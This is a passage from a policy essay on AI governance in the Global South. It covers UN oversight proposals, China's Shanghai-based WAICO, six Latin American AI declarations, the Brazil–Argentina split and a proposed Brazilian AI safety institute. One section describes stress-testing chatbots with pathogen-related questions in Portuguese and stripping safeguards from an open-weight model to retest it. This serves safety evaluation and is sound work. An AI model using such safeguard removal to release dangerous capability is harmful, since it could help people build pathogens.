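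On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That goes well beyond what the Dialogue was set up to do. *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that the second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, so governments could discuss a draft there if one is ready by then. Guterres's term ends this month, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

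### A new organisation in Shanghai

China offers Southern governments another international body to join, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July, nine days after the Geneva meeting closed, 29 countries signed an agreement to found it. Ethiopia was among them, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Ethiopia's technology ministry said the organisation would promote beneficial, safe and fair AI.

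China offers some of what Southern governments lack. In Geneva, Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai and sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that countries in the South have too little capacity for technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting. He presented China as helping to build that capacity through the UN. The Latin American groups had asked for much the same help.

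As a founder, Ethiopia may be able to influence the new organisation's work from the start, which it can't do in a network it doesn't belong to. But China will host the staff and may well supply much of the money. A government that joined to escape American influence could end up testing models with Chinese methods. The value of membership to Ethiopia depends largely on whether its own officials learn to run the tests, including on Chinese models.

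### Six Latin American agreements in three years

Latin American governments have had no trouble agreeing on texts about AI. The table lists the main ones.

| Date | Place | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Santiago | First ministerial declaration on AI ethics |
| August 2024 | Cartagena | Declaration by 17 countries on cooperation over responsible AI |
| October 2024 | Montevideo | Second ministerial declaration and a first roadmap; 20 countries attended |
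| June 2026 | Santo Domingo | Third ministerial declaration and a new roadmap, agreed by 20 countries |
| November 2026 | Madrid | Ibero-American AI alliance, without Argentina and Paraguay |
| December 2026 | São Paulo | Digital agenda to 2028, approved by 24 countries |

The texts have become somewhat more practical. The Montevideo roadmap set out priorities for the following year, though Levy Daniel (2025) found in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* that it didn't address AI safety. The 2026 plan includes a group of experts to combat disinformation, according to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*. DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the Dominican Republic will chair the regional working group until 2027. This makes at least one government responsible for following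 up.

It is much less clear who will pay. In their paper, the civil society groups that met during the Santo Domingo summit still ask for a regional innovation fund and predictable long-term financing, which suggests that governments have not provided enough. National budgets offer little help, since only Brazil and Colombia have budgeted for their own AI strategies.

Levy Daniel points out that the agreements contain no mechanism to make governments keep to the principles they sign. The ministers had planned to meet every year, but the third summit came 20 months after the second.

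Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts about cooperation for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student report from the Geneva Graduate Institute. They conclude that binding regional agreements are unlikely soon, and recommend starting with a shared classification of risks and a common system for reporting incidents. Both would be cheap and wouldn't require companies or governments to reveal sensitive technical details. A shared register might have helped officials in La Guajira, Colombia, who were negotiating to adopt the Salta pregnancy model, by letting them look up the criticisms of it before going further.

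### New presidents and the split between Brazil and Argentina

A declaration is a political commitment that a government can drop whenever it wants. Chile, Colombia and Uruguay, which hosted the first three agreements, have all changed president since, and Levy Daniel notes that governments in the region often discard their predecessors' AI policies. Brazil has just taken over the presidency of the regional digital agenda, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026). Brazil's next presidential term begins in January.

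Argentina shows how much an election can matter. Javier Milei became president in December 2023, less than two months after the Santiago summit. His government has discouraged regulation, hoping to attract investors and turn the country into an "AI hub", while Brazil's Senate has passed a general AI bill. Argentina would probably reject a regional rule strict enough to satisfy Brazil.

Ministers from Latin America, Spain and Portugal launched an alliance in Madrid on 3 November 2026 to promote responsible AI and strengthen the region's digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty. Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the alliance, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). The accompanying declaration has thirteen priorities, according to El Día's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar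 su soberanía digital* (2026). The ministers passed the alliance to their heads of state for adoption, according to Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026).

The other governments went ahead without Argentina, so it didn't have a veto. But the alliance can't negotiate for the whole region with Google or the United States, and a company that dislikes a common standard can point to Argentina as an alternative. Paraguay is also absent, and most Guaraní speakers live there. Without its ministries and schools, an alliance that wants to protect the region's languages will find it harder to test models in Guaraní.

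Technical work might withstand these disputes better than common rules would. Argentina's government can reject regulation and still want to know whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice in Spanish. A university in Buenos Aires can share test questions with one in São Paulo without approval from either national government.

### What could a Brazilian institute do?

Two organisations in Rio de Janeiro, the foreign-policy think tank CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed a Brazilian AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. The general AI bill that the Senate passed doesn't create one. The name combines two jobs that can conflict, because a body that promotes AI may hesitate to publish bad results about a product the government has just bought. Including opportunity may also help the proposal win support from ministers who think safety slows growth.

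The usual objection is that Brazil has no frontier laboratory and no special access to the strongest models. Developers have let the British and American institutes test some models before release. A Brazilian institute might have to wait until release and test the same version everyone else uses.

This would limit what the institute could learn. Suppose its staff ask a public chatbot 100 questions, in Portuguese, whose answers would help someone make a pathogen. It answers five and refuses the rest. The institute knows that the safeguards mostly work in Portuguese, and it can tell the developer about the five failures. It doesn't know whether the model could have answered the other 95. To find out, it would need a version without the safeguards, and the result would matter a lot if somebody later found a way around them. An institute that can test only public chatbots also can't warn anyone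 before release.

Staff could still examine the internal workings of an open-weight model such as Latam-GPT, remove its safeguards themselves and repeat the test. They could also check released commercial models in Brazilian Portuguese after each update and publish refusal rates by language, which developers rarely provide.

The institute could also test the systems that ministries plan to use. A benefits chatbot consists of a model, instructions, a database and staff who handle complaints, any of which can cause it to fail. Singapore's follow-up paper for the network recommends testing such systems under realistic conditions. A ministry can make access for testers a condition of the contract, so Brazil wouldn't have to rely on a laboratory to grant it voluntarily.

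France's follow-up paper is useful for an institute with little money. It advises evaluators to decide first who will use a result and what finding would change that person's decision, then to start with quick tests. Following that advice, Brazil's institute might begin by testing a system that a ministry is about to buy, and leave tests involving pathogens to the British until it has the staff to run them.

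An institute might eventually get Brazil a seat in the international network, though India's absence shows it might not. Brazil would have a better chance of influencing the members' guidance if it brought a tested set of Portuguese questions and a draft on how to check graders in several languages. ITS Rio could also share the questions through the Southern network with Mozambique and Angola, where Portuguese is an official language.

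Within Brazil, the institute's influence depends on whether anyone acts on its results. Brazil's data-protection authority has forced Meta to change how it informs Brazilians about AI training, without a seat in the network or early access to a model. If the authority or a large ministry used the institute's findings to demand changes, a developer would have a reason to fix the five failures.
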